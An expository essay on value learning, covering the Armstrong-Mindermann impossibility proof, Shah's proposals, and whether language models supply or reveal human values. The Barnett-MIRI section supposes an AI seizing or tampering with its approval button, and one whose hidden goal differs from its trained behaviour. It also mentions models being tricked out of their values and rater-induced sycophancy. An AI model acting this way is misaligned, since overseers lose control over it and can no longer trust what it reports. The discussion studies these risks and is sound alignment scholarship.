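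The network took in a map and a reward function and produced a policy, so it corresponded to the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Once it had learned to plan as a character did, the researchers could search for the rewards that would make it reproduce the character's behavior. They then computed the best policy for those inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward that policy earned.

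Because of the proof, they knew they would have to assume something. They assumed throughout that a character plans in the same way in similar environments. One method also used 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn the planner, before inferring the rewards in another 1,000. A second method had no known rewards but assumed that the character was close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then let it adjust to the character's behavior while it learned the rewards. For comparison, they also trained the network on a fixed model of the character. The averages over all twelve characters were:

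| What the method assumed about the planner | Share of maximum reward earned |
|---|---|
| Learnable from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Close to optimal, then adjusted to the data | 86.4% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Only that it stays the same across tasks | 2.6% |

The last method did about as well as optimizing a random reward function. Yet it predicted the characters' actions better than the other methods did. When the researchers moved the walls in the grids, it predicted 72% of the optimal character's actions, compared with 64% for the method that began near optimality. This result illustrates, on a small scale, Christiano's point that a model can predict a person's behavior well without giving a usable account of what the person wants.

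Learning the biases therefore helped, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planning algorithm and tested it on the optimal character, the score rose from about 86% to 98%. The exact algorithm also scored at least 87% on every biased character without noise, although it assumed that they were optimal. The biases evidently did little damage in these grids because, as Shah told Filan, it mostly mattered whether a method found the square with the highest reward. The exact algorithm did far worse with some noisy characters, scoring only about 9% on one whose only flaw was noise. Shah and his colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need a mixture of learning from data and built-in knowledge of particular biases.

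The assumptions would be harder to justify for real people. Shah and his colleagues acknowledged that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Researchers also rarely know exactly what someone is trying to achieve, although Filan mentioned that economists work around this by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one.

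### Shah's escape routes

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah listed ways around the 2018 arguments. They aim for a utility function that is good enough, even if not exactly right.

One route is to assume a model of human mistakes and hope that it is close enough. Shah cited *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which builds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into an inference program. Human subjects given the same choices as the program also took such biases into account when inferring preferences. A second route is to look inside the planner, which for people means studying the brain. A commenter proposed starting with the psychology of values, because people revise their values as their understanding of the world changes, and a fixed utility function does not describe that process.

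Another possibility is to optimize less, so that errors in the utility function do less harm. "Quantilizers", for example, choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best. Shah did not think uncertainty about the utility function would solve the problem by itself. Once an AI had learned everything it could, it would average over the remaining possible utility functions and maximize that average, which is itself a single utility function.

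He also suggested giving AI systems the assumptions people seem to use to interpret one another. Programmers could encode the idea that regret is a bad sign, or that lying about one's values resembles lying about facts. One commenter doubted that people have any special skill at interpreting one another. If someone told him that one business owner was pursuing profit and another was failing on purpose to pursue losses, he could not tell which was which. Shah replied that he would disbelieve the story because he has a strong prior that people pursue what they want. He thought that people infer goals surprisingly well given the proof, perhaps because they are born with such a prior. Another commenter suggested that people use their own similar brains to simulate others, which would explain why they find it harder to understand those whose minds work very differently.

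Shah's remaining suggestion was to compare what people say with what they do. Both count as behavior in the proof, but an AI could assume that the two should mostly point to the same values, and follow rules for resolving conflicts between them. If Maria says every morning that she wishes she had skipped the cake, her words are evidence that she eats it out of weak will, and the AI would need a rule for weighing them against the fact that she eats cake again that night. Shah knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts, but he was optimistic about the idea.

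## The view that language models supply the missing assumptions

In 2023 Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the impossibility proof, argued that language models offer a way around it. He still held that nobody can deduce people's goals from their behavior without normative assumptions. But language models have learned the assumptions that people use to interpret one another from a vast amount of human text, and a user can draw these out by asking questions. Armstrong concluded that language models can supply the step the proof had shown to be missing, from a description of what someone does to a description of what she wants.

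### Kasparov's two opponents

Armstrong was replying to Stuart Russell, who had questioned whether the proof mattered in practice. Russell's example was a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

Russell gave a fuller version of the objection in the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *Human Compatible*. He granted that the reversed reading is logically possible. Kasparov might want to lose but choose so badly that he keeps finding the best move, and his delight at winning might be a failed attempt to look unhappy. But Russell objected that this reading makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigns every time he could checkmate in one move, it makes no sense to say he wants to win.

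Russell therefore assumed what he calls minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. From easy cases like this, an observer can work toward harder ones, such as the games of Go that Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo because he could not calculate the winning moves. Russell did not think that he and Armstrong radically disagreed. He wasn't worried that an observer might read people's preferences backwards, since people infer each other's preferences reasonably well all the time.

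Minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption. It rules out the reversed Kasparov, but it would also count Maria's nightly cake as a preference, because choosing between cake and salad takes no calculation. Yet Russell lists weakness of will among the ways people depart from rationality.

Armstrong replied that when he played chess against his young daughter, he sometimes tried to lose without making it obvious, to encourage her. Sometimes he failed because she missed the opportunity he had left her. Kasparov wants to win when he plays in public for $700,000, but he would probably not play his best against his own daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. Armstrong's point was that context matters and that an AI does not automatically know what the context means. Both kinds of dollar are colored paper, and no objective fact about the universe makes one kind worth more.

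Russell could answer that people trade goods for real dollars but not for Monopoly ones, which shows that they value the real ones, assuming they are minimally rational. So the example does not refute his rule, but it shows how much an observer has to know about human life before the rule gives the right answer about a particular game. Russell made a similar point in the interview, saying that people act within a hierarchy of commitments and that an observer who ignores it will misread them.

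Armstrong tested whether a language model has this kind of knowledge by describing the 1997 match to GPT-3 and asking about Kasparov's intentions. The model answered that he definitely wanted to win, and mentioned his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's daughter, it answered that his intentions were hard to know but that he probably cared more about her enjoying chess than about winning. Armstrong also asked whether someone shouting insults at people wished to help them. The model answered no, and described the insults as a sign of anger or frustration. After a further question, it answered that the insults might be meant to help if the people had done something wrong.

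These answers are sensible, but they are weak evidence. Armstrong chose cases that are obvious to a person, and GPT-3 could have learned from the many texts about Kasparov and Deep Blue. The chess prompts also require GPT-3 only to identify what someone wants, not to separate a value from a systematic mistake. Other researchers have since tested that ability. Armstrong claimed only that GPT-3 had some judgment and that its successors would have more.

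### From text to goals

Armstrong's argument can be set out in six steps:

1. As the proof shows, an observer needs normative assumptions to infer values from behavior.
2. People make such assumptions when they interpret one another, and their verdicts often agree.
3. People write many of these verdicts down, and much of their other writing takes them for granted.
4. A model that predicts this text well has to reproduce the verdicts, because they affect which words come next.
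5. A user can get a verdict on a new case by describing it and asking.
6. A language model can therefore infer what someone wants from a description of what she does, even though nobody has written the assumptions out by hand.

One difficulty is that writing also counts as behavior in the proof, so text by millions of other people is just more behavior. If a model predicts that most people would say Maria gives in to temptation, that tells us about Maria only if we also assume that people are roughly right about such things.

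That extra assumption is normative but short. Like Armstrong's program that looks for an agent's reward function in its code, it is an instruction that points to complicated information stored elsewhere. Before language models, one could apply it only by asking people about each case. Some economists now use models to apply it. *Revealing life preferences through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explores whether models trained on human text can reveal stable preferences about life outcomes and policy that are hard to measure with ordinary surveys.

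People's judgments about rationality vary, as Armstrong and Mindermann stressed, and this is a reason to distrust the shortcut. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A language model has learned from writers who disagree with one another, so its answer may depend on whose judgment a prompt brings out. This matters little in Kasparov's case, where nearly everyone agrees, but in contested cases someone still has to decide whose judgment counts.

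One reader of Armstrong's post thought the missing information could come from biology instead. The reader argued that because natural selection produced humans, their rewards should be related to reproductive success, and their imperfect ways of deciding should be efficient in the environment where they evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea. They thought it might supply a prior over human planners but would be extremely difficult in practice. Like Christiano, they also pointed out that people's goals differ from what evolution selects for.

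### A pretrained model as a prior

The argument also connects with Armstrong and Mindermann's concession that their theorem fails in a language designed so that the correct account of a person has a very short description. A pretrained model is close to such a language, though nobody had to design it around that account.

Any model that assigns probabilities to text also defines a code, in which a sentence with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits. The more likely a sentence is, the shorter its code. Suppose that a model reads a description of Maria's life and meals and then gives four readings of her behavior these invented probabilities:

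| Reading | Probability | Length |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to eat well but gives in at night | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| She loves cake but deprives herself at noon | 1 in 32 | 5 bits |
| She values whatever she happens to do | About 1 in a million | 20 bits |
| She always picks the food she values less | About 1 in a billion | 30 bits |

The last two readings are among the shortest in an ordinary programming language but the longest here, and observing more of Maria's meals would not change that. The model has supplied the prior assumptions about planners that her behavior could not. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only languages where it takes little extra code to turn one reading into another.

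How much the prior helps depends on the case. For Kasparov in 1997, the reversed reading would be extremely improbable. But weak will and self-denial are also reversals of each other, and they are only three bits apart in the table. When people are undecided between two readings, a model that has learned from people will tend to give them similar probabilities.

The comparison with the proof is also inexact. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complete accounts of a person, which specify a value for every outcome and an action for every situation. The sentence "she gives in at night" is short because it leaves out nearly all of that, including how much pleasure Maria would give up for her health. The model would have to fill in the rest consistently. The code also works only for someone who has the model, which consists of billions of numbers. So on this view, human normative assumptions can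 be enormously complicated, as long as pretraining has captured them.

### Running the model in reverse

Sören Mindermann, the other author of the proof, suggested a different way to use a language model. He doubted that asking it directly for someone's goals would be reliable. Text rarely states that a person did one thing and must therefore have wanted another, and when it does, the statement is often inaccurate or incomplete, because goals are hard to put into words. Behavior is easier to describe. Mindermann therefore proposed giving the model a goal, having it predict the behavior, and then inverting the result to infer goals from behavior:

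P(goal | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a language model is given the premise that Maria wants to eat healthily. It might predict salad at noon with probability 0.9 and cake at night with probability 0.4, since people with that goal often lapse. Multiplying these gives 0.36 for a day with both. If the premise is instead that she just wants whatever tastes best, the figures might be 0.2 and 0.8, which give 0.16. If the two goals started out equally likely, then after she eats both meals the healthy one has a probability of 0.36 / 0.52, or about 69%. An observer who assumed that people never slip would have to reject both goals, because each conflicts with one of the meals. The language model replaces the planner in the proof, and its predictions of how people lapse replace a handwritten model of mistakes.

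Mindermann recognized that several goals might fit the same behavior, but thought more varied data could show which one was right. For example, Maria might ask a colleague to stop leaving cake in the kitchen. This view is consistent with his theorem because the language model now fixes the planner.

His doubt about text applies to this method too. A model learns how people with a given goal behave from passages that mention both the goal and the behavior. If writers misjudge or misstate goals, the model instead learns how people behave when others credit them with that goal. Inversion needs fewer explicit inferences about motives in the training data, but it still depends on writers getting many goals right. Armstrong had a simpler method in mind, which was to ask a chatbot to predict a person's preferences, then ask it how one could check the prediction and what further information would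 help.

### Pretraining or feedback?

Another reader tried Armstrong's prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, gave the same results Armstrong got. The original model produced a huge range of creative text that was useless for the purpose. The reader asked whether human feedback was therefore necessary for inferring values and, if so, who should organize it.

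The original model was a base model, so it may have contained the relevant assumptions without tending to answer questions, in which case feedback only made existing knowledge easier to elicit. Alternatively, the feedback may have taught the model which interpretations of people are sensible, in which case part of the missing assumption came from OpenAI's raters. The reader's comparison fits both explanations. A better test would give the original model a story about the match and compare the probabilities it assigns to two endings, one where Kasparov is pleased to have won and one where he is disappointed.

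*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on a model's values. It examined which words reward models score highest and lowest in response to users' prompts. Models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically in their values from models built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. The base models' word probabilities showed the same patterns. This supports Armstrong's claim that pretraining instills normative assumptions, but it also means that different base models instill different assumptions rather than one shared set of "human normative assumptions".

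To the extent that feedback does contribute, the raters' role matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgments to more cases, provide independent evidence about moral or social facts, or have some authority of their own over what the system should do. If they extend the designers' judgments, the company supplies the assumption that decides between readings of Maria. Armstrong's argument fits best with treating ratings as evidence, because it relies on people being roughly right about one another.

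### What the description leaves out

Armstrong added two caveats to his conclusion. The first was that language models work on descriptions, so an AI that used one to learn human values would also have to mean what people mean by words such as "human" and "flourishing". One reader expected this to be easy for capable models, since language reflects the world it describes. Armstrong replied that if a model's goals were expressed in words, it could understand the world perfectly well and still be under pressure to stretch those words to make the goals easier to meet. The second caveat was that such concepts would have to extend correctly to situations nobody has met. By 2026 this had become his main concern, and *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) set out a research program devoted to it.

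In another 2026 post, Armstrong described a test of how much a model relies on the description it is given. He adapted the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows", who is small, pale and a bit stupid, and argues that this is not a real human. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 noted the resemblance to the old story but insisted that the fellow was human, and did not mention that he might be a chicken. Armstrong acknowledged that the prompt was misleading, which was its purpose. He thinks language models are good at weighing concepts against each other once someone has picked out the right ones, and that picking them out is a separate skill.

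The same problem arises with much more ordinary descriptions. Someone who tells a model that Maria "gave in" or "treated herself" when she had cake has already interpreted her choice, in the first case as weakness of will.

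## The view that language models already give a usable account of human values

Armstrong used a language model to infer a person's wants from a description of her behavior. A more direct method is to ignore her behavior and ask the model which outcomes are good. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could already answer such questions nearly as well as an average person. He concluded that a problem many people had considered central to AI safety was easier than they had expected.

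### A function that answers questions

Barnett calls the problem value identification. Solving it requires a function that rates how good any outcome is. He considers the function adequate if it rates outcomes about as well as people do.

Barnett's evidence came from ordinary use of GPT-4, which generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and followed the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. He expected later models, which would handle images as well as text, to do this better. One could then describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good or bad, and use the answers as a "human value function". He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that models would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people do.

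Barnett distinguished having such a function from having an AI that merely understands human values, because such an AI could lie about them or stay silent. Anyone could get GPT-4's judgments by asking. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that value identification was completely solved.

In Maria's case, the 2018 approach would have an AI observe her meals and use a model of her mistakes to decide whether the cake is a lapse. With Barnett's method, someone would describe two possible years of her life, one with cake every night and one without, including how each affects her health and enjoyment, and ask a language model which is better. This method doesn't consider how she chooses. The language model has to weigh pleasure against health, and it learned how people do that from their writing.

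### MIRI and the 2018 essays

Barnett was replying to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superhuman AI, rather than to Shah's series. He focused on earlier writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from the building's center, and the device throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares described two tasks: designing a process that learns the right objective, and making sure the AI really maximizes it. Barnett took this as evidence that MIRI had expected both tasks to be hard.

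Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected AI to understand language only just before it reached human-level intelligence, too late for that understanding to help. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language abilities so early. A later review of Barnett's post focused on timing. The reviewer recalled that in 2007 people knew a superintelligence could extract human values but expected it to kill them first. By 2023, a language model could extract approximate values while it was still safe to ask. This version of the claim doesn't depend on whether MIRI ever thought AI would misunderstand people.

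The argument bears on the premise, shared by the 2018 essays and MIRI's writing, that nobody has a way to obtain even a rough statement of human values that a machine can use. Christiano considered it a wide-open problem to infer "any reasonable approximation" of what a person wants, even from a complete record of what she would do. Barnett's function is a candidate for such an approximation, and it doesn't require inferring a reward function from people's choices. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because the model learned from text containing people's judgments about what is good, and those judgments already include normative assumptions.

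### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He thought the hard part was giving an AI the right preferences. An AI's predictive model can contain an accurate picture of human values while its choices serve some other end. Yudkowsky compared the usefulness of this picture to that of smooth ball bearings for someone building a perpetual motion machine. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much has to get into the AI's preferences.

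Bensinger explained why preferences should be harder to instill than knowledge. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. Poor reasoning that causes mistakes about human psychology will probably also cause mistakes in biochemistry or economics, so training on many different tasks tends to correct it. But caring less about human welfare doesn't make an AI worse at predicting the movements of stars, so training it to predict them wouldn't correct its preferences.

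The commenter 1a3orn objected that developers choose what training penalizes. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct as much as false beliefs. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI trained to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI might actually want to calculate digits of pi, but believe that making diamonds is the best way to do this. It would do as well in training as an AI that wants diamonds, so training would not favor either one.

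Like Maria's meals, the AI's behavior fits more than one goal, so the developers need a further assumption to tell which goal it has. Unlike an observer of Maria, they can inspect the system's internal workings, although they understand these only partly.

Some readers doubted that the distinction between knowing and caring was clear for GPT-4. One asked what evidence could show that the model only predicted human preferences rather than held them. Another pointed out that GPT-4 is useful because predicting a helpful answer and giving one are nearly the same thing for it. A third accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether a much more powerful model would still do so under pressure. Experiments on whether models act on what they know can help settle this.

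Barnett complained that Yudkowsky had refuted a claim Barnett never made. Barnett's post states several times that MIRI did not expect AI to lack an understanding of human values. In a 2024 exchange under Yudkowsky's essay about wishes, Barnett argued that a usable function should matter anyway. If human values are hard to instill because they are complicated, developers could instead get an AI to care about the output of a particular function, which is simple to refer to even though the function itself may be complicated.

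Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's preferences. The function has to exist physically, for instance as a person who presses a button to approve of what the AI does. An AI trained on the button might discover that it can get the same result by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, since evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and they could use other AI tools to help.

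Yudkowsky's objection does not refute Barnett's narrow claim, because a function can evaluate outcomes well even if no AI pursues what it measures. But the objection makes the claim less reassuring. Barnett himself said that his post was not about how to make an AI care about human values.

### Phoning a stranger

One commenter summarized the disagreement in terms of information, saying that human values are too complicated for an AI to acquire by chance, but that a single line of code now seems to identify them by asking GPT-4 what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary of his side.

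Bensinger answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Since people capable of ordinary moral reasoning were available long before GPT-4, he asked what a machine with the same ability would add. He suggested one possible benefit: it could produce huge numbers of new moral judgments without anyone having to hire thousands of people.

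Another commenter thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would know little about the decision, could not take in all the relevant information, and would be slower and less intelligent than the AI asking. A language model built into the AI, by contrast, could use everything the AI knows and follow its reasoning as it happens.

A language model can apply human judgment at scale. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, learned from about 40 people and then scored responses that none of them had seen. Building such a model into the AI would be a further advantage. But neither advantage makes the model's moral judgment better than a stranger's. If a stranger's values would be unsafe for a powerful AI to maximize, an equally good copy of them would be unsafe too.

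A similar disagreement arose over *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a summary of two papers for a January 2026 conference that set mathematical lower limits on the difficulty of alignment. A commenter suggested that after pretraining, developers only need to supply a short pointer to human values. The reply was that a pointer can be short only if pretraining has already ruled out the alternatives, so the limit applies wherever the information comes from. The commenter agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. This seems right. Developers already pay for pretraining to make their models useful, and information about human values comes with it, though this doesn't settle how accurate that information is.

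### Two meanings of "human values"

Soares doubted that GPT-4's moral answers tested anything difficult. In his example, Alice is in labor and needs to get to the hospital, but the car has a flat tire. He considered knowing to call 911 the easy part of specifying values, and thought the hard part was identifying concepts that are still worth pursuing when a very powerful system optimizes for them. He thought that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not demonstrate this ability.

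Barnett replied that GPT-4 understood much subtler moral points than Alice's case requires. He asked Soares to name something that people could do but models still could not do by, say, 2028. Soares said that ordinary people cannot single out such concepts either, at least not directly or in a form suitable for a superintelligence. He said that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing the AI to whatever they would conclude after proper reflection.

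Soares then proposed testing whether a model trained only on text written up to 1990 would come up with an indirect approach of this kind when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to pass. Even a model that passed might not be safe to use for setting a superintelligence's goal, because small flaws in its understanding of how people reflect could grow into large differences in the final goal. But he also said that value learning is not all that hard if indirection works, and that most of the alignment problem is getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all.

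Another commenter thought that the two sides meant different things by "human values". On this reading, Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations, while MIRI meant the result of idealized reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Asking GPT-4, or a random person, is enough to learn reported values. Finding out what people would value after reflection requires inventing new moral ideas and arguments, which the commenter considered about as hard as inventing things in science and engineering, and far beyond GPT-4, a 2023 model. The commenter was also unsure whether the idealized version is coherent.

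Maria might say that she values her health and loves cake. After years of thought, she might decide that her worry about cake was mostly vanity, or that she had been unfair to her older self. A perfect record of her opinions today might not include either conclusion.

Barnett agreed that a full solution would require the idealized version. But he pointed out that MIRI had recommended starting with an AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, and had expected even those to be difficult to specify. He thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on this smaller problem. His post also quotes Yudkowsky's later statement that by alignment he does not mean matching human values exactly, and that current techniques cannot even make it close to certain that an AI will not kill everyone.

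Barnett also asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike power would destroy the world. A commenter, Vaniver, answered "probably yes", arguing that someone can be a good neighbor without being a good judge or general, and that people have given little serious thought to how to rule the world well. Much of the disagreement depends on the answer to Barnett's question. If a decent person with unlimited power would be safe, a faithful copy of ordinary moral judgment is most of what a statement of values needs to provide, but otherwise a better copy will not help much.

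### The argument since 2023

Barnett restated his point a year later without relying on what MIRI had believed. He wrote that around 2015, many people expected developers to give a general AI a precise goal, perhaps a utility function written in a programming language, and expected the AI to pursue that goal to a disastrous extreme. Language models instead usually do what their users mean. Seth Herd, another participant in these debates, called the original post important but "not well executed", and Barnett agreed that careless wording had led readers to misinterpret it.

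A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong makes the broader claim that language models have shown alignment to be tractable. It starts from a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness has to define the word, and must eventually reduce the definition to mathematical operations and locations in computer memory. Language models learn what "happiness" means from how people use it. Training on human feedback, or on a short list of principles in plain English, gets the model to behave accordingly. In one of the post's examples, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and the model correctly infers that it should tell the child to ask a parent.

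The post divides alignment into choosing values, loading them into a system, preventing anything from erasing them, and ensuring they produce acceptable results across many situations and over long periods. It says loading has seen the most progress, but warns against concluding that the rest is easy. People still disagree about which values to choose, and commercial pressure may not favor good ones. Users can trick models into abandoning their values, and models sometimes fail without any trickery. Because models lack effective long-term memory, developers have so far faced the easiest version of the problem, in which values only need to last until the conversation ends. The post also says that human-level conduct would not be good enough, because people now hand over so much work to these systems.

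Those admissions weaken the claim that loading has succeeded. Another writer on the forum argued that if a cleverly worded message can put a model into an unaligned state, the model never internalized the values. The post also exaggerates how completely researchers had ruled out this kind of progress. It says earlier discussion of AI risk assumed that nobody could convey human intentions to a computer, but in 2018 Leike and colleagues were already proposing to learn them from feedback.

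Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes a shift in some researchers' views. In 2019 prominent AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, debated whether AI could ever understand human values. The leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how to teach such a system human values. Since pretraining on human text replaced that approach, some researchers have come to think, contrary to the article's title, that alignment is mostly solved.

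### As good as an average person, or safe to maximize?

Barnett's post describes a solution to value identification both as a utility function that an AI can safely optimize and as a function whose judgments match those of ordinary people fairly accurately. He treats these as the same thing, but his evidence from GPT-4 supports only the match with ordinary people. Shah's definition of ambitious value learning requires a function that an AI far more capable than people can safely optimize.

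Suppose a function judges 999 out of every 1,000 plans correctly. If an AI proposes one ordinary plan, a mistake is unlikely. But if it searches a million plans for the highest score, the function will misjudge about 1,000 of them. If even one of these is a terrible plan that scores higher than every good one, the AI will choose it. *Thoughts about how RLHF and related prosaic approaches could…* similarly warns that, even in a model with a robust concept of kindness, very small differences from the human concept could be fatal if a sufficiently powerful agent optimized for it. How accurate language models' judgments remain under optimization is an empirical question.

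Barnett accepts part of this. In the discussion of his post, he wrote that a human-level specification of values might produce "weird bugs" when "optimized to the extreme", so superintelligent AI would require further work on supervision. He regards that as a separate problem, but for Shah's purposes it is part of the original one, because the goal of ambitious value learning was to find a function that would not break down when a superintelligence maximized it.

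Even the unlimited data that Shah assumed would not close the gap. More text from more people would help a model predict human judgments, but a model that predicted them perfectly would also repeat people's mistakes, including those about the truly new situations that Shah thought especially hard.

The two standards also differ in what the function takes as input. MIRI once described the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's value. GPT-4 judged a few sentences written about an outcome. If those sentences leave out a side effect, even a perfect judge of them can approve the wrong outcome. A commenter on Barnett's post added that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot and dangerous as a robot, because acting in the physical world gives it more ways to exploit any difference between its values and people's.

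Shah allowed that an imperfect utility function might lose very little value, and he listed optimizing less strongly as a possible way around the 2018 arguments. Barnett's plan is more modest than Shah's goal. He would use a language model's judgments as a reward model to train AI systems of roughly human ability, assuming that developers can get those systems to pursue what the reward model measures. He gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working. Millions of such systems could then help people supervise more capable ones. The values of those more capable systems would still have to be safe at a level of ability where nobody has tested them.

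## The view that the 2018 objections still apply to language models

Armstrong and Barnett both treat human text as a record of judgments about what people value. Skeptics can answer that writing is just another kind of human behavior, which the 2018 arguments already took into account. On this view, language models give developers a very good description of human behavior, but inferring values from it still requires assumptions that the description does not contain.

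### Text is behavior too

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already knows everything Maria would write, so her diary and letters give it no new information. Adding other people's writing doesn't help either, because the theorem also applies to the whole population of writers treated as a single agent.

Suppose most people who write about someone like Maria say that she gave in to temptation. At least three things could explain this. They may want to describe her accurately and be good at it. They may want to seem disciplined, and so call other people's pleasures weaknesses. Or they may be repeating a stock phrase without having any view about her. The phrase is good evidence about Maria's values only if the writers are trying to be accurate and mostly succeed. Reading more won't settle which explanation is right, because any further text, such as an essay accusing diet writers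 of posturing, also has an author with motives.

Pretraining fits this argument closely. A perfect language model would give the right probability for every possible next word after any text. That is a version of the lookup table Christiano assumed, although it covers only writing and describes many people instead of one. Better prediction therefore brings developers closer to having what his argument took as its starting point.

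A perfect language model given the words "Maria had cake again because" might, to use invented figures, assign a 30% probability to endings about willpower, 25% to endings about deserving a treat and 5% to endings about diets being a waste of a life. These probabilities describe what people write. To infer what Maria values, someone has to add a rule, such as taking the most common ending, the one a doctor would write, or the one her friends would write after a long talk with her. These rules can give different answers, and the model predicts text equally well whichever one its users adopt.

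Developers and users apply such rules all the time, mostly without stating them. A prompt that asks for a nutritionist's opinion favors a different group of writers than a chatbot's default persona does. Raters add their own preferences, including one for agreement, which can make a model sycophantic. These choices all favor some readings of Maria over others, so each is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. His 2023 argument relied on the short assumption that people are roughly right about one another. The skeptic replies that this assumption is short only because it doesn't specify which people, or how to ask them.

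### The ethical no-free-lunch principle

Luca Rivelli of the University of Padua defends a similar position in the proceedings of IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025). Under his "ethical no-free-lunch principle", no machine can learn an ethics from data unless people choose, at some stage, which ethics it should learn.

The first part of his argument extends Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" to moral writing. A language model trained on the sentence "lying is wrong" learns the descriptive fact that these words tend to occur together in certain contexts. Developers who train the model only on texts from one moral outlook have chosen that outlook themselves. If they include every outlook, the texts conflict, and nothing in the data determines which should prevail.

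The second part uses the no-free-lunch theorems. An algorithm can learn only with biases that suit its task, and Rivelli argues that such biases have moral consequences. His example is a hospital program that estimates each patient's probability of being at high risk. If the staff set the alarm at a probability of 0.80, they get fewer false alarms but miss more of the subtle early cases. In the third part, he argues that applying a norm requires the participation of the people it affects, though he concedes this is his weakest point.

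Rivelli's main example of a system trained on moral judgments is Delphi, whose training data included 1.7 million commonsense judgments from crowdworkers. It did well on benchmarks but tended to fail in culturally unfamiliar situations. He attributes these failures to cultural biases and moral choices built into the system.

The dilemma about training texts seems right, but it proves less than the principle's name suggests. The principle shows that someone is responsible for the choice of values, but not that the choice is hard to make well. Rivelli counts any human choice as confirmation, including the choice of training data, and few defenders of language models would deny that people make such choices. Armstrong's position requires only that a few simple choices be enough. The no-free-lunch theorems also average over worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, so they give little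 reason to expect failure in the actual world.

### When the data fit several reward functions

In RLHF, developers assume a simple planner for their raters instead of trying to learn one. Some ambiguity about the reward function remains even if that assumption is true, although making it might seem to avoid the 2018 proof. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied which reward functions would still fit an unlimited amount of data, both for demonstrations of behavior and for comparisons between sequences of events.

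The ambiguity may or may not matter, depending on how people use the result. Let R* be the true reward function and R′ the one that the system learns. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

for every R′. An AI that only needs Maria's best policy, for example, can ignore the scale of her rewards.

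Other ambiguities are harmless only while circumstances stay the same. Suppose half of Maria's buses run late. She may value a punctual ride at 3 and a late one at −1, or the reverse, because she likes to read at the stop. Either way, a bus ride is worth 1 on average. Cycling on a dry day is worth 2, so she cycles, and her choice doesn't show how she feels about late buses. She would lose nothing if an AI that chose her transport guessed wrong. But if the city builds a bus lane and every bus becomes punctual, the AI should send her by bus if she values a punctual ride at 3 and by bicycle if she values it at −1.

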